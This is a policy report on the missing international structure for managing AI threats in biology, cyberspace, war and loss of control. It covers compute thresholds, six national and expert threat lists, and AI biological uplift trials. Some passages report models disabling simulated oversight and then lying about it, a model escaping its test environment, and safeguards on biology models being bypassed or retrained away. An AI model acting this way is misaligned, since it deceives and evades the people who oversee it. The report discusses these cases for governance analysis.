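# Shared AI threats in biology, cyberspace and war, and the missing international structure to manage them

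## What counts as a formal structure, and what is missing

Governments that disagree about most of AI policy worry about much the same large-scale harms. An AI system could help someone make a biological weapon, or make cyberattacks faster and cheaper. Armed forces could let software decide whom to kill. An AI system could also act against the people who run it, who might be unable to stop it. Even the United States and China, which compete hard over AI, agreed in September 2026 on a hotline to alert each other to high-risk AI incidents, according to The Irish Times article *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

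They have not agreed on a body to manage the dangers. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), described the international efforts so far as "mostly disjointed and reactive" in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). Chatham House, a London think tank, was harsher in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026). It considered the United Nations, the European Union, the G20 and several other forums, and concluded that none had delivered substantial progress on global AI governance. A busy summer of AI summits followed. Whether the conclusion still holds depends on what counts as a structure, which needs defining.

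### The vocabulary of the threats

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, such as the newest models behind the best-known chatbots. Governments have started to use the category in policy. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models" and a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

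Frontier models are dual-use, meaning they serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, so possession alone does not show intent. A model does the same work to find flaws in a bank's software whether an engineer wants to fix them or a thief wants to exploit them. By contrast, an inspector who finds a stock of nerve agent learns something about the owner's plans.

Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do harm, compared with the tools they had before. Suppose a student can complete three of the ten steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and five with a model. The uplift is the two additional steps.

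Much of the worry about uplift concerns non-state actors, groups or individuals acting without a government's authority. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A state with its own weapons laboratories probably has less to gain from a chatbot's help than a sect does. A treaty among states can restrain a sect only through the laws and police of the country where it operates.

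Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), an article on the US-China rivalry, points to an episode involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* summarises the episode as a model under test escaping its environment. That fits the first part of the definition, acting against operators' intentions, but the larger fear is of a system that its operators try to stop and can't.

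A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model's developer has extra duties. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Regulators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but it is only a proxy for what the model can do.

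### Declarations, treaties and organisations

A declaration states intentions but creates no legal duties. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, for example, governments at the first AI Safety Summit wrote that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" without taking on any legal obligation.

A treaty creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets the rules for such agreements, defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". A document's name therefore does not determine its legal status: a "charter" or a "protocol" can be a treaty, and an "accord" may have no legal force. When AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, President Trump called their pledges "morally binding", according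 to The Indian Express's *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, but no court enforces a moral obligation.

An organisation is a standing body with its own decision-making organs and staff. States usually create one by treaty, but many treaties do not establish an organisation.

Signing a treaty is usually not the same as joining it, though people often confuse the two. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that when a treaty calls for ratification, as most do, signature confirms the text and expresses a willingness to continue the process. It also obliges the signatory, in good faith, not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state consents to be bound when it later ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. Even then, the treaty may not take effect until enough other states have ratified it.

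The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* had 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, but only the European Union had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio notes in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026; roughly, "Signing is easy, complying is harder").

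Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. In arms control, inspectors count missiles or measure uranium. A trained AI model is harder to monitor because it consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, which anyone with access can copy like any other file. The specialised chips used for training are easier to find because they are physical and expensive, and a large cluster needs a great deal of electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains the full text of an example treaty, therefore devotes an appendix to ways of locating existing AI chips and bringing them under monitoring.

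### A four-part test

A formal structure is a standing international arrangement that has all of the following:

- A mandate that covers the threat in question. A body for civilian AI has no say over targeting software, however good its rules are.
- Duties on its members, so that a government can be in breach and others can say so.
- Permanent staff, who keep working between summits and after the ministers who made the promises have left office.
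- A means of checking. Without one, members have to take each other's word, which rivals rarely do.

The test covers only form, so a body could pass it and still do its job badly, and an informal arrangement can do some good. There is also a reasonable case for not pursuing a formal structure yet. Greminger backs a proposal from the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, for a light global compact with shared definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and collective response mechanisms, arguing that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. Such a compact might well be easier to agree on, but minimum safeguards that nobody checks would protect a country only as far as it already trusts the others.

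The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil flight, counts as a formal structure. Governments created it through the Chicago Convention of 1944. ICAO's mandate comes from the preamble, where they wrote that the abuse of aviation "can become a threat to the general security" and that they wanted aviation to develop "in a safe and orderly manner".

The duties come from the convention and its annexes, where ICAO sets standards in areas such as crew licensing, the rules of the air, airworthiness and the transport of dangerous goods. According to Legalblog.ie's *The ICAO*, an Irish legal guide, ICAO's Council decides disputes without the vote of the state concerned, and the case can then go to a tribunal or the International Court of Justice. If an airline defies the outcome, all other states must keep it out of their territory. A permanent Secretariat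 with its own technical and legal bureaus serves an Assembly of 193 states and a Council of 36.

ICAO began regular, mandatory audits of its members' safety oversight only in January 1999, after widespread concern about its quality, according to *USOAP Background and Evolution*, ICAO's history of its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme. The first audits covered three of the annexes. From 2005 the programme covered the safety provisions of all the annexes, with about 40 audits a year. Auditors assess whether a state has put in place eight "critical elements" of an oversight system, as ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP* explains.

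The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits only the laws, resources and other capacities through which each government supervises its own aviation industry. It does not inspect airlines or airports. It publishes aggregated safety results and shares the results of its separate security audits with other member states in confidence.

On a strict reading, ICAO lacked the fourth part for about half a century, which is a reason not to dismiss a young AI body merely because its checks are weak. ICAO also audits governments, which matters because private companies build most frontier models. An AI body that did the same would examine how well governments supervise those companies, without having to enter a laboratory itself.

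### The gap

To count as a formal structure here, an international arrangement must include both the United States and China, have a mandate over the danger in question, place duties on its members, and have permanent staff and a means of checking compliance. As of December 2026, no arrangement meets this test for even one of four dangers: AI-assisted biological attack, AI-driven cyberattack, loss of human control over military decisions, and loss of control of AI systems.

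Many separate arrangements exist. The United Nations has a scientific panel, whose co-chairs decline to recommend policies, and a dialogue among all 193 member states, which has a mandate to meet only once more, as Tanner and colleagues report. The hotline between Washington and Beijing is for warnings. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspectors, but its mandate is nuclear. The Council of Europe's convention has signatories outside Europe, including Japan and Uruguay, but China has not signed and the treaty is not yet in force. It aims for consistency with "human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (Council of Europe, 2026). There are also principles and summit declarations, which The Indian Express describes as "vocabulary without obligation".

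A Chinese initiative comes closest to the missing structure but falls short of it. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders include Russia, Brazil and Serbia, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The United States is not a founder.

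Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, went through the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO is to have a Council and a Secretariat, and one of its purposes is to address AI risks collectively. On paper, then, it has staff and a partial mandate, limited to civilian AI. Its members will owe annual contributions. The functions Magliveras lists range from matching supply with demand among members to coordinating technical standards, and none resembles an audit. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so the organisation could start work soon and be very small at first. Veronika Blablová, writing in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from a Slovak institute for Asian studies, observed that little was yet known about how it would function and saw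 it mostly as a container for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries.

The European Union's AI Act also comes close to a formal international structure, because it is binding and has officials to enforce it. But it is the law of one bloc, so although it applies to American and Chinese companies when they sell in Europe, it puts no duty on their governments.

### Why the United States and China matter most

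A structure without the United States and China would miss most of what it was meant to govern. Tanner and colleagues cite a United Nations panel's July 2026 finding that the United States accounts for roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for 15%.

The United States has a five-to-one advantage over China in computing, but its lead in models is far smaller. In February 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American one, and in March 2026 Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). The field moves quickly and the exact margin will have changed since March, but which two countries lead has been more stable. The Indian Express calls China the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability.

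Chinese models are also used widely abroad. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download the published weights and run them. A year before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, American models handled around 70% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many companies' models. By the time of the summit, the figure was closer to 30%, according to The Brussels Times. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and these figures measure volume, not revenue. Still, a body limited to Washington and its allies would have no control over models that people across Asia, Africa and Latin America already use, while a body led by Beijing without Washington would leave out three quarters of the computing power. A deal between the two looks necessary, but it would not be sufficient, because nobody can recall weights that are already public.

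The clearest request for something close to a formal structure came in September 2026, when more than 20 leaders endorsed a call from Norway and Finland for mandatory independent testing of frontier models before deployment and for international reporting of incidents. They also asked United Nations members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Neither the United States nor China signed the call.

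The United States rejects the mandate itself, while China objects to intrusive verification. Trump told the United Nations that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, and said of closer cooperation with China, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", as The Irish Times reported. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for a consensus-based global framework at an early date. But in Chatham House's assessment, China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. Even if the United States accepted the mandate, negotiators would therefore still lack an agreed method of inspection.

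## The threats governments name and how far their lists agree

A formal international structure needs a mandate that names the dangers it covers. Governments seem unusually close to one another on what those dangers are. Since 2023, officials and scientists from very different political systems have published lists of large-scale AI threats that overlap heavily. It is harder to judge how much this overlap matters, because most of the lists are not binding, several share authors, and almost all leave out armed forces.

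### Six lists

The Bletchley Declaration, the oldest list, is now mostly of historical interest. It was signed by 28 countries and governments, including the United States and China, according to ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*. The signatories distinguished intentional misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added disinformation as a risk that frontier models might amplify.

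The Bletchley governments also asked for a regular scientific assessment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition, produced with guidance from more than 100 experts, some of them nominated by over 30 countries and organisations. The published list of nominating governments includes China but not the United States. The report found solid evidence that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI in cyberattacks. It noted that several developers added safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in 2025 because tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop such weapons. In laboratory studies of manipulation, AI systems were at least as persuasive as non-expert humans, but the report found little sign of widespread effects outside the laboratory. It defined loss of control strictly, as AI systems operating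 outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and judged that the systems of 2025 were not capable of this.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is the work of 40 scientists serving in a personal capacity, including two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian. It covers much the same dangers and is blunter about control. It says that science offers no guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence is accumulating that some don't. It is more tentative about biology. AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but the panel considers the actual extent of the risk "poorly understood".

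The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is closer to regulation. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

China's counterpart is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 published in 2024 and revised in 2025. It covers the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, as well as cyberattacks, the manipulation of opinion and AI that escapes human control. In its 2024 requirements for generative AI services, TC260 also told providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, although most of the detailed tests in that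 document concern the content of a chatbot's answers.

The most recent list is the basis for the light global compact that Greminger supports. Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) proposes this compact and bases it on the claim that governments already agree about the worst dangers.

| List | Authors | Whom it binds | Biological and chemical | Cyber | Military | Manipulation | Loss of control |
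|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Governments | Nobody legally | Biotechnology only | Yes | No | Disinformation | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues) | Independent experts | Nobody | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Preliminary Report (United Nations panel) | 40 scientists | Nobody | Yes, outside the military domain | Yes | Outside its mandate | Yes | Yes |
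| EU Code of Practice | Experts, for the European Commission | Companies that sign it | Yes, with radiological and nuclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260 | Nobody directly | Yes, with nuclear and missile | Yes | Not as a separate risk | Yes | Yes |
| *The Essential Convergence* (Strategic Foresight Group) | Think tank | Nobody | Yes | Yes | Nuclear command only, under cyber | Yes | Yes |

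The agreement is less striking because some of the same people worked on more than one of the lists. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and led one of the working groups that drafted the EU code. Two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, which the panel cites repeatedly. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, helped write that report and also spoke at the Strategic Foresight Group's launch.

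This doesn't make the lists wrong, since people in a small field read the same experiments and often reach the same conclusions. But the six lists should not be counted as independent observations. The Bletchley, EU and Chinese texts should count for more than the others as evidence of what governments think, because officials had to put their names to them.

### How the Strategic Foresight Group found convergence

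Sundeep Waslekar, the group's president, and his team examined the laws, regulations and policy frameworks of the European Union and seven countries: Brazil, China, India, South Africa, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. According to *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), a note by ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the launch, they wanted to establish what governments already do, whereas most of the debate concerns what governments should do. The team treated risks as the same concern when the underlying danger matched, even if one government called it "existential" and another called it "frontier" or "catastrophic".

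Four risks came out of the comparison, and ICT4Peace summarises them in a second note:

- Offensive cyber capabilities, such as software that finds vulnerabilities and carries out multi-stage attacks by itself.
- Help with biological and chemical weapons, where non-experts using advanced models can write laboratory protocols that approach expert quality.
- Persuasion and manipulation on a large scale.
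- Irreversible loss of human control, including systems that copy themselves, acquire resources or deceive their testers.

The group chose these four partly because they cross borders, escalate quickly and can spread from one sector to another. Its proposed compact has a narrower aim, to prevent two "ultimate dangers": AI that enables weapons of mass destruction, and AI that could lead to irreversible loss of control. Cyberattack and manipulation are on the list of shared worries but are not separate categories in that aim.

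According to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), the team also ran risk calculations to find out whether dangerous dynamics "decay faster than they propagate", not to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Epidemiologists ask a similar question about an outbreak, which dies out if each case causes, on average, fewer than one new case. The approach puts the burden of proof on developers and lets the team argue for safeguards without claiming to know how likely a disaster is.

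Starting from what governments do is a sensible method because it avoids taking speeches at face value. But the method counts too many things as action. A search for common themes will find the same risk whether it appears in a statute, a draft bill, a guidance note or a company's internal policy. The comparison also leaves out Russia, Britain and Japan. It can therefore show that many governments and companies recognize a danger, but it provides much less evidence of what they are obliged to do about it.

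### Why the lists leave out the military

The Strategic Foresight Group's four risks do not include the loss of human control over military decisions, which is one of the four dangers this report examines. The closest topic the group covers is nuclear command, which it lists under cyber.

ICT4Peace's summary describes governments building AI into their own early-warning and decision-support systems, which leaves leaders less time to think and makes a catastrophic miscalculation more likely, even without a cyberattack. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a column that first ran in Forbes and draws on the group's report, describes a different danger: attackers who use advanced models to probe nuclear command systems. Better cybersecurity would help against these attackers but would not stop a general from trusting a faulty warning.

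The other lists leave the subject out more completely, and the most obvious reason is legal. The General Assembly limited the UN panel to "the non-military domain", so the panel also set aside chemical and biological misuse to the extent that it concerns the military. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the code that applies the Act could hardly cover more than the Act does.

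There is also a practical reason. A civilian regulator can ask companies that want to sell a product for test results and, in some countries, fine those that refuse. It usually has no such power over its own country's defence ministry, let alone a foreign one. The International AI Safety Report also relies largely on published research, and armies publish little about how their targeting software performs.

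Politics probably also affects which threats governments list. When they list biological terrorism or cybercrime, they are usually condemning non-state actors, which they can do together without implicating themselves. If they listed military AI, they would be naming themselves as a source of the danger. Leaving it out makes it easier to bring the United States, China and Russia into the same talks.

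The omission of military AI therefore reflects civilian mandates and is not evidence of how serious the danger is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, which came out of meetings with the Future of Life Institute, had no such mandate and covers nuclear stability and military decision-making alongside biology and cyber. Governments do discuss military AI, but in separate talks with their own vocabulary, so their shared list includes at most three of the four dangers examined here.

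### Words, thresholds and duties

How far governments agree about an AI threat depends on whether they use the same words for it, set the same threshold for action, and impose the same duty on whoever crosses that threshold. They can agree on the first without agreeing on the others, just as two countries may both call drink-driving dangerous but set different blood-alcohol limits and different penalties for exceeding them.

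The lists mostly use the same words, but agreement is weakest on manipulation. In most of the lists, the manipulator could be a criminal, a company, a foreign power or the reader's own government. The UN panel cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably, and it warns that states have growing incentives to shape what models tell people. A democracy worried about forged election videos and a government worried about dissent can both agree to fight "manipulation" and then do opposite things. This is far less of a problem with biological weapons, because hardly any government defends them in public.

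A threshold is a better test, because a number leaves less room for interpretation. The GCSP column finds "a rough consensus" forming around compute and proposes a reference band of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, combined with evidence that a model's capabilities go well beyond what came before. Waslekar put it more modestly at the launch, saying that countries "can agree" on such a level. That is a proposal about what governments might do. The texts themselves differ:

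| Text | Status | Compute threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Framework Act and decree | Law | 10^26 FLOP, combined with capability and social impact | Developers assess and reduce risks |
| EU, AI Act | Law | 10^25 FLOP | Developers notify the Commission, test models, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| China, AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance | No FLOP figure | Graded risk management |
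| US, executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary scheme | Officials designate models through a classified process | Up to 30 days of government access before release |
| US, Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Aims at a level comparable to 10^26 | Nothing unless Congress passes it |
| California, SB 53 | State law | 10^26 FLOP | Developers report critical safety incidents |

The claim holds for South Korea and California. At the federal level, President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for reporting until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The federal government now has only a draft bill and a voluntary scheme.

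The evidence for agreement on 10^26 is weakest for China. According to the GCSP column, TC260's framework has a dedicated tier for advanced systems "near the same marker", but the column quotes no clause or figure. The 2025 version of the framework grades risk by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it runs. A Chinese regulator could turn those criteria into a numerical threshold, but without one the framework does not show that China agrees on 10^26.

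The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold below the proposed band, at a tenth of the bottom and a hundredth of the top, and the column gives no European figure. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text needs about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. EU law presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, but the model falls below the thresholds in South Korea and California.

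A tenfold difference need not prevent a deal. If the compact set only a minimum, the EU could keep its stricter rule, much as countries with tough food standards belong to looser trade agreements. But European companies might then press the EU to raise its threshold to the international level. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Bengio and colleagues found that recent improvements came increasingly from work done after initial training and from extra computing power during use, so the size of the initial training run may become a weaker indicator of what a model can do. The Strategic Foresight Group accepts part of this point and wants regular reviews of the band as algorithms improve.

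Governments differ more on developers' duties than on thresholds. The EU and South Korea impose legal obligations on developers. New York's RAISE Act gives companies about 72 hours to notify the authorities of a serious incident, and California also requires reports. The US federal scheme is voluntary, concentrates on cybersecurity and, as the GCSP column points out, "pointedly rejects mandatory licensing or preclearance". On that evidence, the federal government accepts that pre-release testing is a good idea but has not required any company to do it.

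Some of the remaining evidence for shared duties does not come from governments. For China, the column relies partly on a framework that the Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, developed with Concordia. For the United Arab Emirates, it relies on the policy of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. Both documents may influence how these organizations test models, and the Shanghai framework is a useful sign of what Chinese researchers take seriously. But a company that departs from its own policy has not necessarily broken any law, and no foreign government has a right to complain.

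The UN panel's survey of the field also found no unified mechanism for managing risk across jurisdictions and no comparable standards for evaluating models. Developers that do restrict dangerous models set their own thresholds for danger, without external verification.

### Whether the consensus is real

The best argument that the agreement is real is that it has lasted. The Bletchley list has survived changes of government, a trade war over chips and three years of rapid technical progress. Its main items also appear in Chinese guidance and European rules that officials wrote for their own purposes. Some of these rules cost companies money, and parliaments in Europe and South Korea probably would not have passed them just to support a communiqué.

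There are also signs of agreement between the United States and China, the two powers that matter most. According to the GCSP column, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in May 2026 that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced AI models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The column also argues that international cooperation on civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance began with narrow, practical measures, and that the larger institutions came later. If that comparison is right, the governments' matching vocabulary in 2026 is roughly what one should expect at the start.

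Sceptics can reply that verbal agreement is easy, since nobody loses anything by opposing engineered pandemics. The Strategic Foresight Group concedes in its report that AI safety governance is becoming "increasingly multipolar" and reflects regional priorities, according to Founding Fuel. The group also observes that some countries avoid discussing extreme risks, because a country's view of AI's dangers depends on how much AI it builds and uses. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, closely ties safety to inclusion and institutional readiness in his foreword to the International AI Safety Report. For many governments, access to AI is the more urgent worry. The UN panel cites a finding that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

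Governments seem to agree at least that biological attacks and cyberattacks are dangers. They wanted to stop both long before chatbots existed, and AI only changes how the attacks might happen. They know roughly what they are trying to prevent, though they still have to settle thresholds and duties.

Loss of control is different, because experts disagree about whether the danger exists. The GCSP column lists it among "the four risks nobody disputes" but also calls it the most debated of the four. According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others consider such scenarios implausible because they believe either that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

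Bengio and colleagues say that a severe loss of control would require an AI system that could undermine its operators, tended to use that ability, and was in a setting that gave it the opportunity. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. Models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested, which makes reassuring results harder to trust. But the agents of 2025 lost track of long tasks, usually failed in basic ways when they misbehaved, and could not reliably copy themselves to new computers.

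Those reassurances are quickly becoming outdated. They rest on evidence from before December 2025, and according to the same source, the length of task that agents could complete alone had been doubling about every seven months. The UN panel's July report describes agents that already violate instructions, and later still a model under test escaped in the episode involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. These developments do not settle whether humans could permanently lose control of an AI system, but they weaken the claim that the early steps are purely hypothetical.

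Governments can study loss of control and take some precautions against it without agreeing on how likely it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) includes methods for assessing the risk among its priorities. Sceptics can support that work as readily as anyone else, since it might prove them right. Precautions that take little effort, such as warning another government when a test goes wrong, also make sense even if loss of control is fairly unlikely.

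Governments may find it harder to agree on more burdensome duties. A government that puts the chance of disaster at one in ten might accept a rule that delays its best models by a year, while one that puts it at one in a million would see the same rule as an advantage for its rivals. Bengio and colleagues add that researchers cannot yet say how likely a model must be to undermine control before compulsory safeguards are justified, and that even an agreed threshold would be hard to apply because different capabilities may combine in unexpected ways. Two governments could therefore sincerely describe loss of control in the same words and still have no shared basis for deciding when a developer has to stop.

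## Biological threats and the Biological Weapons Convention

International law covers biological attack better than any other danger on the shared lists, at least on paper. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has banned biological weapons since 1975, and its 189 members include the United States, China and Russia. Of the four parts of a formal structure, it has a mandate and duties, but very few staff and no means of checking compliance. How much those gaps matter now depends partly on how much AI helps someone trying to make a pathogen, and the evidence on that is mixed.

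### Where AI could help an attacker

General-purpose language models can help people find scientific knowledge, plan work and understand why an experiment failed. Biological design tools are more specialised models, trained on proteins or genetic sequences, that predict what a change to a protein will do or propose new proteins and even whole genomes. Language models are most useful to people who lack knowledge, while design tools suit people who already have a good deal of it, because the tools produce only a sequence, and making it work in a living organism takes a laboratory and skill.

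*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews how far both have come. Researchers used Evo, a family of design tools, to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked. Chan and colleagues know of no published study showing that a new human pathogen designed by AI worked. To be dangerous, a new virus would also have to spread between people, cause disease and get past the immune system.

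The line between the two kinds of software is blurring as general models learn to operate specialist tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that the combination may have capabilities that evaluators would miss by testing each part alone. The safeguards on design tools are also weak. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but another team restored a modest part of the missing ability with further training. Chan and colleagues also cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. A closer look at 57 leading tools found that 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

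### What the uplift trials found

The most realistic test so far took place in a working laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the ordinary internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had no protocols and had to work out which materials to request.

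Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance. They also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help). Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

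So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a real effect. On the main measure, the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Results were very different for work done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and exercises, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with AI and working with the internet alone. The other 47, who could program, typically did one long task under one condition. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts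 on three of the four question sets that experts also answered. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of them reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information.

The comparison with experts makes the novices look better than they are, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Participants also knew whether they had AI, and a few found the questions from two public test sets online. These flaws probably don't explain a fourfold difference. But answering questions correctly is much easier than producing a live virus, as Hong's participants showed.

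Chan and colleagues reach roughly that conclusion. They say AI already helps a lot with digital work but much less with physical work, which depends on skills learned by practice. They also cite a later analysis that argues experts overstate this practical barrier and that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. A beginner may still be unable to follow accurate guidance. But both trials used models that are now several generations old, so the laboratory result is a poor guide to what a novice could do in December 2026.

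People with some training, resources or access may also be a greater concern than novices. Chan and colleagues expect someone with a university course in biology to gain more from AI than a novice, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. An organised group can pool skills and equipment, and an insider already has access to a laboratory. States with weapons expertise probably gain least in relative terms, though a small improvement could matter more in their hands.

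### Refusals and open models

The best public record of attempted misuse, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is consistent with this. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that it includes five cases of biological research, after which Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards. The users were scientists. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that some wanted help with grant applications for gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, and that others worked on bird flu variants that might spread to mammals.

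Anthropic could not determine whether the work was legitimate and blocked it as a precaution, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* recounts one case in which the company's filters let an answer through because the stated aim was to weaken a pathogen. Anthropic could read these people's requests and still could not tell what they intended, and an inspector who finds a fermenter has even less evidence of intent.

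Anthropic could at least close the accounts, but a developer can't cut off people who run its open-weight model themselves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports on an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit, of GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the testers' dual-use biology tasks. Because such tasks also have legitimate uses, this does not prove that GLM-5.2 would help to build a weapon, and some legitimate scientists would welcome a model that doesn't turn them away. But even if Z.ai had trained the model to refuse, users could have trained it to stop refusing.

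### Screening DNA orders

A design on a computer does no harm until someone makes it. Many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies, so the order is a natural place for a check. Suppliers compare each sequence with known dangerous ones and look into suspicious customers. AI design tools make this comparison less reliable because they can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar, while its function may remain intact.

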